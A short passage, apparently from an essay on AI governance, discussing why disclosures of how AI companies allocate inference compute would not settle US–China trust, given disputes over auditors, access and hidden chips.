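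An allocation disclosure would not settle that on its own. Beijing would be most interested in the share of inference that goes to research, but that figure would come from an American company's log, checked by an American auditor. The AI Futures Project expects that agreeing on auditors would be harder for the United States and China than for the US government alone, and that both countries might demand deeper access than a domestic rule requires. MIRI expects each country to assume the other is hiding chips.
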